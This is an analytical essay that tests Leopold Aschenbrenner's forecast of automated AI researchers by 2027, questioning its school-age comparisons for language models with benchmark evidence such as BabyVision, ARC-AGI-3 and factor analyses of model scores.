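# Would a second GPT-2-to-GPT-4-sized jump produce automated AI researchers?

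## The argument and its six steps

A language model is a program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, and can then write, answer questions or produce code. GPT-2, released by the American company OpenAI in 2019, could write a few plausible sentences in a row but had trouble counting to five. GPT-3, from 2020, could keep a story coherent over several paragraphs, correct grammar and do very basic arithmetic. GPT-4, from 2023, could write and debug fairly sophisticated code, and it outscored the great majority of high-school students on the exams they take.

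In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, based a forecast on that sequence. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*, he likened GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. He argued that the resources going into the models would grow by about as much again by the end of 2027, now about a year away. A second jump of the same size would then lead from the high-schooler to something like a PhD-level expert and, with some further engineering, to a system that can do the whole job of an AI researcher. He called this "strikingly plausible" and wrote that it requires believing only in straight lines on a graph, not in science fiction.

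Aschenbrenner was born in Berlin in 2001, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated as valedictorian at 19 (Lutz, 2026, *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*). In his own short biography (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 2024, *Leopold Aschenbrenner*), he mentions research on economic growth and then a place on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. He says it did so because he sought outside experts' comments on a safety document, which OpenAI regarded as leaking sensitive information (The New Atlantis, *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*). The essay appeared two months later as the first chapter of a 165-page series, and he launched an investment fund alongside it.

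So he has a financial stake in the forecast. The fund made most of its gains on AI infrastructure, lost an estimated $30 billion in July 2026, and still holds an early stake in the AI company Anthropic, Lutz reports. His financial interest is a reason to discount his confidence a little, though it also suggests that he means what he says. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) describes a letter of 24 November 2026 in which he tells investors to expect AI far beyond human ability in 2028. According to *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, he predicts in the letter that Anthropic's model Claude will fully automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, and that an automated researcher better than any human will arrive by the end of that year. His date for automated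 research has not changed since 2024. He also concedes in the letter that he assumed the curve behind the Claude dates and did not fit it to data.

### Counting the inputs

An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Two OOMs are a factor of 100, five are a factor of 100,000, and half an OOM is a factor of about three. Counting in OOMs turns multiplication into addition, so improvements from different sources can be added together.

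Aschenbrenner adds up growth from two sources. One is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The other is algorithmic efficiency, which improves when better methods reach the same performance with less computation. Effective compute is the product of the two. Suppose a lab trains its next model with 100 times as much computation as its last one, using a new method that needs only a tenth of the computation for the same result. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 100 × 10 = 1,000, or 2 + 1 = 3 OOMs. With the old method, the lab would have needed 1,000 times as much computation as it used for its last model to get an equally good new one.

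For the first jump, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, Aschenbrenner takes his compute figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It put GPT-2's training at about 4 × 10²¹ operations and GPT-4's at between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵, which he reads as growth of roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. He adds 1 to 2 OOMs for better algorithms. That part is harder to estimate because the leading labs had stopped publishing their methods, and he infers some of it from the fact that GPT-4 cost users about as much at release as GPT-3 had, despite being far more capable. The total is 4.5 to 6 OOMs.

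He expects the second jump to be 3 to 6 OOMs by the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5. He considers two OOMs of extra compute very likely, and three plausible with a computing cluster costing $100 billion or more. Algorithms would add 1 to 3. His best guess is a little higher than his own trendlines imply, since half an OOM a year from each source makes 4 OOMs in four years. Reaching 5 would take the larger cluster. At the bottom of his range, the second jump would be clearly smaller than the first.

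These totals exclude a third kind of improvement, which Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling: changes that let a model use abilities it already has. He compares early language models to a person who has to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. The models did much better once people prompted them to reason step by step. Another unhobbling is training on human ratings, which gets a model to answer a question instead of just continuing the text. Others include tools such as a web browser, room for more text in the model's context, and agent software that has one copy of a model make a plan and another criticise the result.

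The best evidence for the idea in Situational Awareness comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On METR's set of agent tasks, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time. Further training raised this to 20% in the version OpenAI released, and better training of that kind, together with tools and agent software, raised it to nearly 40%, all with the same base model. Aschenbrenner thought such gains were roughly as large as the growth in effective compute but hard to measure on the same scale, so he counted them separately. Each jump therefore combines growth in effective compute with a separate change, from raw text predictor to chatbot in the first jump and from chatbot to agent in the second.

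### From preschooler to AI researcher

Aschenbrenner does not number his argument, but it comes apart into six claims:

1. GPT-2 was like a preschooler and GPT-4 like a smart high-schooler.
2. Inputs will grow by as much again by the end of 2027.
3. Equal growth in inputs brings an equal gain in ability.
4. An equal gain, starting from high-schooler level, reaches PhD or expert level.
5. Unhobbling turns the expert chatbot into a drop-in remote worker.
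6. AI research is a job that such a worker can do.

Most of the essay covers steps 2 and 3. For step 3 he points to the regularity of past progress. In OpenAI's own results, for example, performance on coding problems improved smoothly over six OOMs of compute when measured in the right way. His main worry about both steps is the supply of text. Meta's Llama 3 was trained on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Common Crawl, a dump of much of the internet, contains about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Labs can train on the same data repeatedly, but after about 16 passes further repetition adds almost nothing. He guesses that they will find a way round this, perhaps by having models practise on problems and learn from their own attempts, as AlphaGo did by playing Go against itself.

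If steps 2 and 3 hold, money, chips and ideas will keep coming through 2027, and each OOM will bring as much improvement as the last. Whether anyone gets an automated researcher still depends on steps 1, 4, 5 and 6, and a reader who fully accepts the trendlines can reject any of those.

In step 1, Aschenbrenner concedes that comparisons between AI and human intelligence are difficult and flawed, and calls this one "highly imperfect", though still informative. He also acknowledges that GPT-4 was uneven, much better than a smart high-schooler at some tasks and unable to do others. He attributes most of the gaps to hobbling and argues that the raw intelligence was mostly there already. This ties step 1 to step 5 more closely than the list suggests, because "smart high-schooler" describes partly what GPT-4 did and partly what he thought it would do once the hobbling was removed. If some of those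 gaps were real gaps in ability, the label was too high. This problem is separate from the objection that exam results are a poor basis for such labels.

Step 4 gets surprisingly little space given how much the argument depends on it. Aschenbrenner says that crossing the same gap again would likely lead to models that outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field. He compares AI to a child who develops about three times as fast as a human child, has just finished high school, and will soon take your job. He also has some evidence from GPQA, a set of PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The best model of early 2024 scored about 60%, against about 80% for people with doctorates in the relevant field, and he expected models to close that gap within a generation or two. But GPQA is another exam, and the only other support for step 4 is the comparison with a child. Children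 who have gone from preschool to high school usually keep developing, but we can't tell from the OOM count whether a model will too, or how far one more equal step would take it.

Step 5 is much more concrete. Aschenbrenner defines a drop-in remote worker as an agent that joins a company like a new employee, reads its documents, messages colleagues, uses its software, and can work alone for weeks to finish a big project. In his account, GPT-4 fell short of this in three ways. It lacked the background that an employee picks up in the first month, it could not use a computer the way a person does, and it could not think for long. He estimated that GPT-4 could make good use of only hundreds of tokens of reasoning, which he equates with a few minutes of a person's thought, whereas a project of several months would take millions.

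That last gap is about four OOMs of extra computation while the model is working rather than training. Aschenbrenner bases his estimate of its value on a 2021 study by Jones of the board game Hex, in which about 1.2 OOMs of additional computation during play substituted for 1 OOM of additional training. If something similar held for language models, he writes, four OOMs of computation during use might be worth about three of training, very roughly the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4. That is a big assumption, because Hex has fixed rules and a clear winner, and most office work has neither. Still, the estimate explains why he thought a drop-in remote worker might not need a base model much better than GPT-4. On his view, step 5 could come true even if step 4 fell somewhat short.

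The argument for step 6 is in the next chapter of Situational Awareness, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*. Aschenbrenner describes AI research as work that can be done entirely on a computer, without a laboratory or robots. Researchers read the literature, come up with questions or ideas, run experiments to test them, interpret the results and start again. He adds that some of the field's biggest advances were simple in hindsight, such as adding a layer's input back to its output, or fixing an error in earlier work on how to scale models. Such ideas may still have been hard to find among all the simple ideas that don't work. He allows that the last 10% of the job might be particularly hard to automate, which could delay full automation to 2028.

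A system that passes step 6 also meets his definition of AGI (artificial general intelligence), which he says must be able to do all of his own or his friends' work as AI researchers and engineers. Elsewhere in the first chapter he predicts that AI will automate basically all jobs that people can do remotely, but his argument needs only automated AI researchers, because they could speed up AI progress itself. He thinks that millions of them might fit a decade's worth of algorithmic advances into a year or less. AI companies already describe a mild form of this loop. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* quotes the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger calling self-improvement, in the broadest sense, "a present phenomenon".

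Aschenbrenner says that the error bars are large. Data could run out before anyone finds a substitute, or the long trendlines could break, and either would undo steps 2 and 3. Unhobbling could stall, which would leave the world with "expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers" and undo step 5. He notes that surprises could also bring AGI sooner. His language doesn't always reflect this uncertainty. Within one essay, he calls the same outcome "strikingly plausible", says it "very well could" happen, and says "we are on course for" it.

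Step 4 is missing from that list of ways to fail, but Aschenbrenner addresses it in an addendum to the first chapter of Situational Awareness, where he admits that nobody knows how many OOMs it takes to reach AGI. He replies that the 2020s will cover more than ten of them, and that progress will slow sharply in the early 2030s, when spending can't keep multiplying and the easy gains in hardware are gone. If the threshold might lie anywhere along the scale, a decade that covers so much of the scale has a good chance of reaching it. This argument is more modest than the six steps, and easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the school-age labels. But it gives no particular reason to expect the threshold at five OOMs past GPT-4, and therefore none to pick 2027.

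## What the school-age labels were based on

From growth in effective compute alone, a reader can conclude that the next models will be better, but not how much better. Aschenbrenner uses the school-age labels to predict that they will be "PhD-level", so it matters how he arrived at the labels.

### From unicorns to exams

GPT-2's best-known output is a news story about unicorns. OpenAI gave it two sentences in which a scientist discovers a herd in a remote Andean valley and finds that they speak perfect English. GPT-2 continued in the same style, but contradicted itself by saying the scientist named the animals Ovid's Unicorn after their distinctive horn and then describing them as four-horned. Aschenbrenner says the example was heavily cherry-picked. Platypus Innovation's *GPT-2* (2019), a blog post from the day after OpenAI announced the model, also says the researchers had filtered out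 poor outputs.

OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), reports that it usually took a few tries to get a good sample. About half of the model's attempts were reasonable on topics that come up a lot online, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

Aschenbrenner uses counting to show GPT-2's weakness. A footnote in Situational Awareness reproduces a list of ten favourite animals that the writer Janelle Shane got from the model, in which the numbering runs from 1 to 5 and then goes back to 3. But Shane was using the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), because OpenAI was still holding back the full version. The full version, which OpenAI was showing off with the unicorns, had 1.5 billion. So the preschooler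 label combines the best work of the largest GPT-2 with a failure of the smallest. In another list, from AI Weirdness' *GPT-2*, the model numbers the years correctly up to the 25th and then skips to the 27th and 29th. Plenty of five-year-olds count like that, so the label could still fit after correcting for the difference in model size.

GPT-2's test results are harder to fit to any age, because it came close to adult performance on some tasks and did much worse on others. In the Children's Book Test, a model has to choose the word missing from a passage in a children's book. When the word was a common noun, GPT-2 got 93% right, against 96% for people. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to, it got 71%, against more than 92% for people. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*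 that GPT-2 matched or beat three of four comparison systems at answering questions about a document, without using the 127,000 training examples available for the task. But its summaries of articles were barely better than three sentences picked at random.

The elementary-school label is less well supported. Besides its stories and basic arithmetic, GPT-3 could use a made-up word in a new sentence and write simple poetry and code. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, by Brown, Mann and colleagues, describes the technical advance, which was that a model with 175 billion parameters could pick up many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. It was sometimes competitive with systems that had extra training for the task. Aschenbrenner also mentions that businesses could use GPT-3 for simple marketing copy, which is not typical elementary-school work.

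The evidence for GPT-4 is much stronger, and most of it comes from exams. GPT-4 beat most high-schoolers on exams including the SAT, the American college entrance test, and Advanced Placement exams, which are college-level exams for high-school students. Dartmouth College's student newspaper, The Dartmouth (2024), gives its SAT score as 1410 out of 1600.

Some of these results suggest ability well above high-school level. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, GPT-4 scored between 43% and 53% around the time of its release, compared with about 40% for a computer science doctoral student who didn't especially like mathematics. In January 2023, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his university midterms by 2029. GPT-4 got an A two months later, with a mark that would have been among the highest in the class.

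Aschenbrenner supported his "smart high-schooler" label for GPT-4 with several examples from the paper "Sparks of AGI", which had used them as evidence of the beginnings of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its abstract, quoted in *Sparks of AGI and What are World Models*, describes GPT-4 as an early though incomplete version of AGI.

### Impressing, scoring and doing

Calling a model "like a high-schooler" could mean that it impresses people as a high-schooler would, that it scores like one on exams, or that it can do what one can do. Aschenbrenner moves between these meanings as he goes up the scale. He says GPT-2's writing would have been impressive for a preschooler, and he says almost the same about GPT-3 and elementary schoolers. For GPT-4 he relies mainly on exam results. By the next stage, the automated researcher, he means a model that can do a job.

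How impressed people are depends on what they expected, and in 2019 few expected a program to write a coherent paragraph. Almost no preschooler could write GPT-2's unicorn story.

Exam scores are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's surprise. But when a teenager passes an exam, we also assume that the teenager can remember last week, follow instructions that change halfway through, and notice when something has gone wrong. Examiners don't check for these abilities because nearly everyone who sits the exam has them, but a model might get the same mark without any of them.

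There was some evidence in 2024 that GPT-4 could do useful work. Aschenbrenner used it every day to help write code and revise drafts, and many high-schoolers would have been less help. But he chose the tasks and checked the results, so his experience doesn't establish that GPT-4 could do the range of things a smart high-schooler can do. Critics of the comparison made this objection.

### What the critics said GPT-4 couldn't do

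Within days of the essay's release, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *AGI by 2027?* (2024) that GPT-4 did some things better than a smart high-schooler, some worse, and very few reliably. Even if it had a robot body, he would not hire it for most of the jobs that high-school students get, such as lifeguard, restaurant worker or grocery clerk. He added that smart high-schoolers also do original work. They enter science fairs with their own ideas, and some design and build computer systems alone, but as far as he knew, GPT-4 did neither.

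*AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) lists similar failures. Models couldn't drive, do accurate arithmetic with long numbers, or handle customer service for a car dealership without a failure that went viral. They also invented court cases for legal briefs and suggested thickening pizza sauce with glue. A typical high-schooler can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, as a model can, but would almost certainly not make either of those mistakes.

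Some of these examples are out of date. In early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Dario Amodei*) that models were writing 90% of the lines of code at Anthropic and that their coding had gone beyond professional level. Amodei sells these models, and he adds that the share of lines is a very weak measure of how much of an engineer's job they do. Still, the high-schooler who builds a computer system alone no longer makes a good contrast with AI, and neither would original ideas.

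Long arithmetic was already a weak example in 2024. Kannegieter reports that GPT-4 never got above 10% accuracy with numbers of five or more digits. But by then ChatGPT could do the calculation by running code, much as a high-schooler would use a calculator.

Invented facts have been harder to get rid of. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised fewer of them. The next month, according to Futurism, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said chatbots could still make simple mistakes in high-school maths and counting, depending on how someone phrased the question. That evidence is more than a year old, and the rate of such mistakes matters more than whether any remain. Even a 1% rate would be too high for a car dealership's chatbot if those mistakes included agreeing to something ruinous.

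Aschenbrenner was forecasting work that people can do remotely, and he says that robotics might take longer. A model's inability to do physical jobs such as lifeguarding is therefore not evidence against his forecast, but it is a reason to qualify the description of the model as a high-schooler.

Both critics also object to the chart that goes with the labels, which shows effective compute on one vertical axis and the school stages on another. Marcus calls the relation between the two arbitrary. Kannegieter says that putting human and model growth on one axis hides how different their strengths are. His objection holds even if every example on his list is out of date, because fixing a model's failures one at a time needn't make it more like a teenager. The model could just as well become superhuman at more things and strange in new ways.

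GPT-2 is the clearest example of a mental age misdescribing a model, because its text sounded adult but often made no sense. When Shane gave the small version an opening about the planets, it went on to write that the solar system has only one sun, Pluto. The grammar is perfect and the vocabulary is well beyond a four-year-old's. Marcus, a persistent critic of these models, grants in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* that GPT-2's sentences were stunningly fluent. Children, by contrast, tend to speak in clumsy sentences but have a fair grasp of what is going on around them. The label "preschooler" averages GPT-2's fluency and its nonsense, which hides most of what was distinctive about it.

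### The preschooler who can learn

None of these examples involves learning, which is what preschoolers are best at. During the preschool years, a child learns to get on with other children, use tools, draw and play games, and has some say in what to practise next. Learning like this is how some preschoolers eventually become AI researchers. GPT-2 couldn't learn this way. Its parameters were fixed once OpenAI had trained it, and it had no way to work out what it didn't know or to collect material and train itself further.

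In the chapter after the one with the labels, however, Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to be superb learners that learn from all their copies at once and quickly build up the equivalent of thousands of years of experience. The ability to learn must therefore appear somewhere between the bottom of his scale and the top, but the labels don't show where.

A single label can fairly be read as describing what a preschooler can do today, whatever the child may later become. That reading works less well for the whole sequence, because children get from preschool to a PhD by learning. If the comparison leaves learning out, it also leaves out our reason for expecting the next stage to follow.

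Newer models gained some ability to learn from material in their context. GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples in its prompt. By 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could learn to translate from English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a textbook and a dictionary in its context. It did so about as well as a person could from the same material. Amodei says trained models are very good at learning and adapting within a long context.

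He also concedes that it is a puzzle why training takes trillions of words, far more than any person ever sees. He suggests that training falls somewhere between evolution and a human's own learning, since a model starts from random numbers and a baby's brain does not. If he is right, the comparison with a child uses the wrong starting point, because much of what training does for a model has already happened before a child is born.

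Models also don't retain what they learn in context. People who read a textbook can practise until the material becomes a permanent skill. Aschenbrenner says in a footnote that models had no equivalent way to move what they learned in context into their parameters. He expected researchers to close this gap, and hoped that having models practise on problems would do it. They may succeed, but that would give models a new ability, which is hard to see as the next year of school.

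### The same models with other ages

Four days after the essay appeared, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, used different labels in a talk at Dartmouth's engineering school. Digital Trends quotes her as saying that GPT-3 had maybe toddler-level intelligence, that GPT-4 was more like a smart high-schooler, and that models would reach PhD level for specific tasks in the next couple of years. The school's own account, by Golec (2024), in *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future*, confirms the PhD prediction, and The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields* reports that she expected it in about a year and a half. Murati and Aschenbrenner agree about GPT-4, but he had left OpenAI only two months earlier, so both may have been repeating a description used within the company.

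Altman used a third set of labels at the launch of GPT-5. According to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*, he said that GPT-3 had felt to him like talking to a high-school student, GPT-4 like talking to a college student, and GPT-5 like talking to a PhD-level expert. An automatic launch transcript on Coconote has the same labels for GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI's leaders had thus compared the same model, GPT-3, to a toddler and then, 14 months later, to a high-school student.

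We can work out what each set of labels would predict by assuming that a toddler is 2, a preschooler 4, a high-schooler 17 and a college student 20, and that each new generation of models adds as many years as earlier generations did. GPT-2 to GPT-4 was two generations, so a second jump of the same size would be two more.

| Labels | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | Years added per generation | Age after the second jump |
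|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | 4 | elementary schooler | 17 | 6.5 | 30 |
| Murati | no label | 2 | 17 | 15 | 47 |
| Altman | no label | 17 | 20 | 3 | 26 |

Aschenbrenner's labels put the end of the second jump at someone a few years past a PhD, which is about what he predicts. Altman's put it at a doctoral student, and Murati's at someone in the middle of a career. Extending Murati's labels backwards gives GPT-2 an age of minus 13. The ages are rough, and small changes to them matter. For example, changing the college student's age from 20 to 21 moves the result from Altman's labels from 26 to 29.

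Neither Murati nor Altman was applying a rule like this, but both put the next stage after GPT-4 at PhD level, as Aschenbrenner did, whatever gaps they had put between the earlier stages. Murati had models going from toddler to high-schooler in one generation, then expected the next to reach only PhD level, and only for some tasks. People seem to have first decided what level the next models would reach and then chosen earlier labels that led up to it.

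Amodei's labels are also inconsistent. Late in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he said models had been at high-school level two years before and undergraduate level the year before, and were starting to reach PhD level. He added that "you can quibble with what tasks and for what". In the interview from early 2026, he still described them as "beginning to do PhD and professional stuff", except in coding, where they had gone further. The label hardly changed between the two interviews, although models improved a great deal.

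People also disagreed about whether the label fit GPT-5. "They're not PhD intelligences," Hassabis said of the current models in September 2025, in an interview reported by Analytics India Magazine. He accepted that they had some PhD-level abilities, but he wanted that level in everything they did. He and Altman may not have disagreed much about what GPT-5 could do, since Altman was describing what it was like to talk to, while Hassabis was asking what it could do reliably. After Murati's talk, a student columnist at The Dartmouth had wished that the moderator had asked what "PhD-level intelligence" means.

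OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* reports that GPT-5 matched or beat experts in roughly half of cases on work tasks from more than 40 occupations. This evidence is more useful because it compares the model with people who do the work, so readers don't need a school stage to interpret it. Aschenbrenner offered no similar comparison between GPT-4 and high-schoolers.

In his defence, he presented the labels as a rough aid, and for some purposes they are good enough. Everyone who has offered a set puts the models in the same order, and nobody who has used both GPT-2 and GPT-4 would say that the distance between them was small. He also said that most of GPT-4's weaknesses were hobbles that engineers could remove, and for arithmetic and much of coding he has turned out to be right. (Whether anything could have counted against that defence is a separate problem.)

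Kannegieter finds it strange that Aschenbrenner admits the comparison is flawed and then keeps using it. A flawed comparison could support a rough conclusion, such as that the next models will be much more capable. But Aschenbrenner's argument requires the second jump to end at a researcher, so the spacing between the labels has to be right as well as their order. Aschenbrenner, Murati and Altman differ most on the spacing.

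## Whether models develop in the order children do

School-age labels imply an order as well as a spacing, so that anyone who has reached a later stage has passed the earlier ones. This is almost always true of people. But if models acquire abilities in a different order, a "PhD-level" model could lack an ability that a researcher uses every hour.

### Giving models tasks for small children

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, looked for this kind of gap in models that accept pictures as well as text. They drew on the psychologist Jean Piaget, who divided childhood into four stages, from infancy, when children learn about objects by handling them, to adolescence, when they can reason abstractly. The researchers chose 12 abilities, assigned them to Piaget's stages and wrote 1,503 questions about images and videos. One ability was object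 permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight. To test it, the researchers filmed someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and shuffling the cups, then asked where the ball was.

The questions went to 230 models and to 20 people recruited online. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 97% on using tools and 85% on working out what someone wants, both above the human average. But it scored only 53% on object permanence, against 88% for people, and 43% on seeing a scene from someone else's position, against 92%. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, had the same weaknesses. Across all 12 abilities, o1 averaged 75%, compared with 69% for GPT-4o and 87% for people.

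Size didn't help much with these weaknesses. The gains from size were significantly smaller on seven of the nine abilities from the earlier stages than on the late-stage abilities, and bigger models were worse than smaller ones at taking another person's perspective. If that pattern had held, a second jump in compute would have improved the late-stage abilities and left the early-stage weaknesses in place.

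I think the study shows less about order than it seems to. Li and colleagues put tool use and understanding intentions in the last stage, but preschoolers use tools, and the researchers note that infants already have rudimentary knowledge of other people's actions. If we move both abilities to the stages where children first show them, two of GPT-4o's best results become early skills. The order also comes from Piaget's theory, not children's scores, because no children took the test. The gaps are real, but "upside-down child" oversimplifies them.

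A smaller experiment in the same study is harder to explain away. The researchers changed the pictures in 45 of their questions so that the right answer flipped. Someone who understands the principle should do about equally well on both versions, but almost no model did. Several, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions, apparently because they recognised a familiar puzzle and gave its usual answer.

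*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested children. Its 388 questions need very little language and involve tasks such as following one line through a tangle, finding two identical shapes, and counting the blocks in a pile when some are hidden. Sixteen adults averaged 94%. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, got 50%, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 34%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 14%. On counting blocks, no model got more than 21%, while the adults made no mistakes.

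Twenty children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school, took a shorter, 20-question version of the test during one class period. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro beat the three-year-olds but trailed the six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points, or four questions, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ages. The gap between models and adults comes from the full test and is far too big to be due to chance in sampling.

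Chen and colleagues suggest the models turn a picture into something like a verbal description and then reason about that. In one question, tangled lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three bins. Gemini 3 Pro described each line's route in words, switched lines where two crossed, and matched the cup and the apple core to the wrong bins.

Those scores date from January 2026, and newer models do much better. Alibaba's Qwen team reports 65.7% for Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, and 85.6% when the model had a tool the team calls CI, presumably a code interpreter. NVIDIA lists 85.7% for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, when it could use Python. Even with tools, both models score below the adults. They also seem to solve the problems differently from people, who see which line goes where without writing a program.

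Qwen's figures also bear on the order in which abilities develop. The previous model, Qwen3.6-27B, had the same number of parameters as the new one and scored only 28.9% on BabyVision, yet it already scored 87.8% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the PhD-level science questions that Aschenbrenner cited. The new model raised that to 89.2%. Qwen's models therefore acquired PhD-level science first and most of their toddler-level vision afterwards. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91.3% on GPQA Diamond but only 12.6% on BabyVision.

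### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The most striking case is a set of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop. The foundation's tests measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it knows. In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and 2, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

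The third version, which the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes in *ARC-AGI-3*, is interactive. On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press one of a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones require the player to combine what they learned in the earlier ones. The designers assumed only what psychologists call core knowledge, which here means knowing that objects persist, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so in principle a player needs no schooling.

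About 500 members of the public played the games before launch. Every game could be solved by people, though not necessarily by every tester. For each level, the foundation set the human baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A model gets full marks for matching that number. Thinking time between actions is unlimited and doesn't affect the score.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's results table lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 7.78% on 9 July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% on 24 July and GPT-6 at 99.95% on 2 September. In November, GPT-6.2 scored 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98%.

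A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on what it is allowed to remember between moves. ARC Prize's standard setup lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In a second setup, adapted to each provider's software, the model keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses older parts of a long game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored higher with the adapted setup at every level of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tried.

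OpenAI had already objected to the standard setup in the summer, claiming that GPT-5.6 would have beaten Opus 5 with two extra settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet ruled out software custom-made for the test but considered general settings available to every customer fair. That seems right to me, since human players can remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Part of the rise between July and September therefore came from the change in conditions, but most of it did not. Even on the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, eight times what ARC Prize had measured for GPT-5.6 less than two months earlier.

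So a very low score on something people find easy wasn't a sign that the ability was years away. The foundation had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after models began finishing the games. But on the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now describes a nearly binary pattern, in which a frontier model plays about as efficiently as a person once it understands how a game works. That would help explain why scores rose so quickly, since a model that is close to understanding the games can score almost nothing, just like one that is nowhere near.

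It is harder to say whether Astra became a better learner in general or only a better learner of games like these. The foundation believes training had already undermined its first two tests. A lab, or a model working for it, can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. As evidence, the foundation cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's numbering of the colours in its reasoning (3 for green and 6 for magenta), although nobody had given it that numbering or told it which test it was taking.

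ARC-AGI-3's designers responded by requiring each game to differ from the others and from existing video games. Astra's notes also look like learning rather than simple memorisation, because it invented a compact notation for each game to record the rules it had discovered, the position of each object and the moves it planned. But if OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of home-made grid games, it might have picked up this habit of exploring and taking notes there, and its notes would look the same. I lean towards thinking the gain is partly general, since three companies reached at least 97% within weeks of one another on games their models hadn't seen. I am much less sure that the gain extends to different kinds of problems.

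ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI either. The games have fixed rules, actions that always have the same effect, and levels with a definite end, while a research project often has none of these.

### Scores that rise together

So far the evidence favours the view that models acquire an uneven mix of abilities rather than progressing through stages as children do. A good argument on the other side is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the rest. If a single underlying quantity drives most of the scores, it makes sense to rank models on one scale, whatever we call the levels.

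Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people long ago and study it with factor analysis. Suppose a few hundred people take ten tests, and those who do well at vocabulary also tend to do well at arithmetic and puzzles. The analyst looks for a hidden number for each person, called a factor, that would account for these correlations. If vocabulary correlates with the factor at 0.9 and arithmetic at 0.8, and nothing else connects the two tests, they should correlate with each other at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The analyst chooses the correlations between each test and the factor that best reproduce all the observed correlations between tests, then checks how much of the variation in scores the factor explains and whether a second factor is needed.

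Ilić and Gignac (2024), in the journal *Intelligence*, found strong positive correlations among the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, and a general factor behind them. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied a closely related method to publicly available models. A single dimension explained nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, and three dimensions explained about 97%. Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, found less support for a single scale. Three factors (reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling) fitted their data on 29 models and 27 tasks better than one factor did.

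Epoch AI puts the idea to practical use with an index that combines many benchmarks into one number per model. GPT-5 has 150 on it, and Claude Opus 4.7, from April 2026, has about 156. (Whether equal steps on such an index are equal jumps is a separate problem.)

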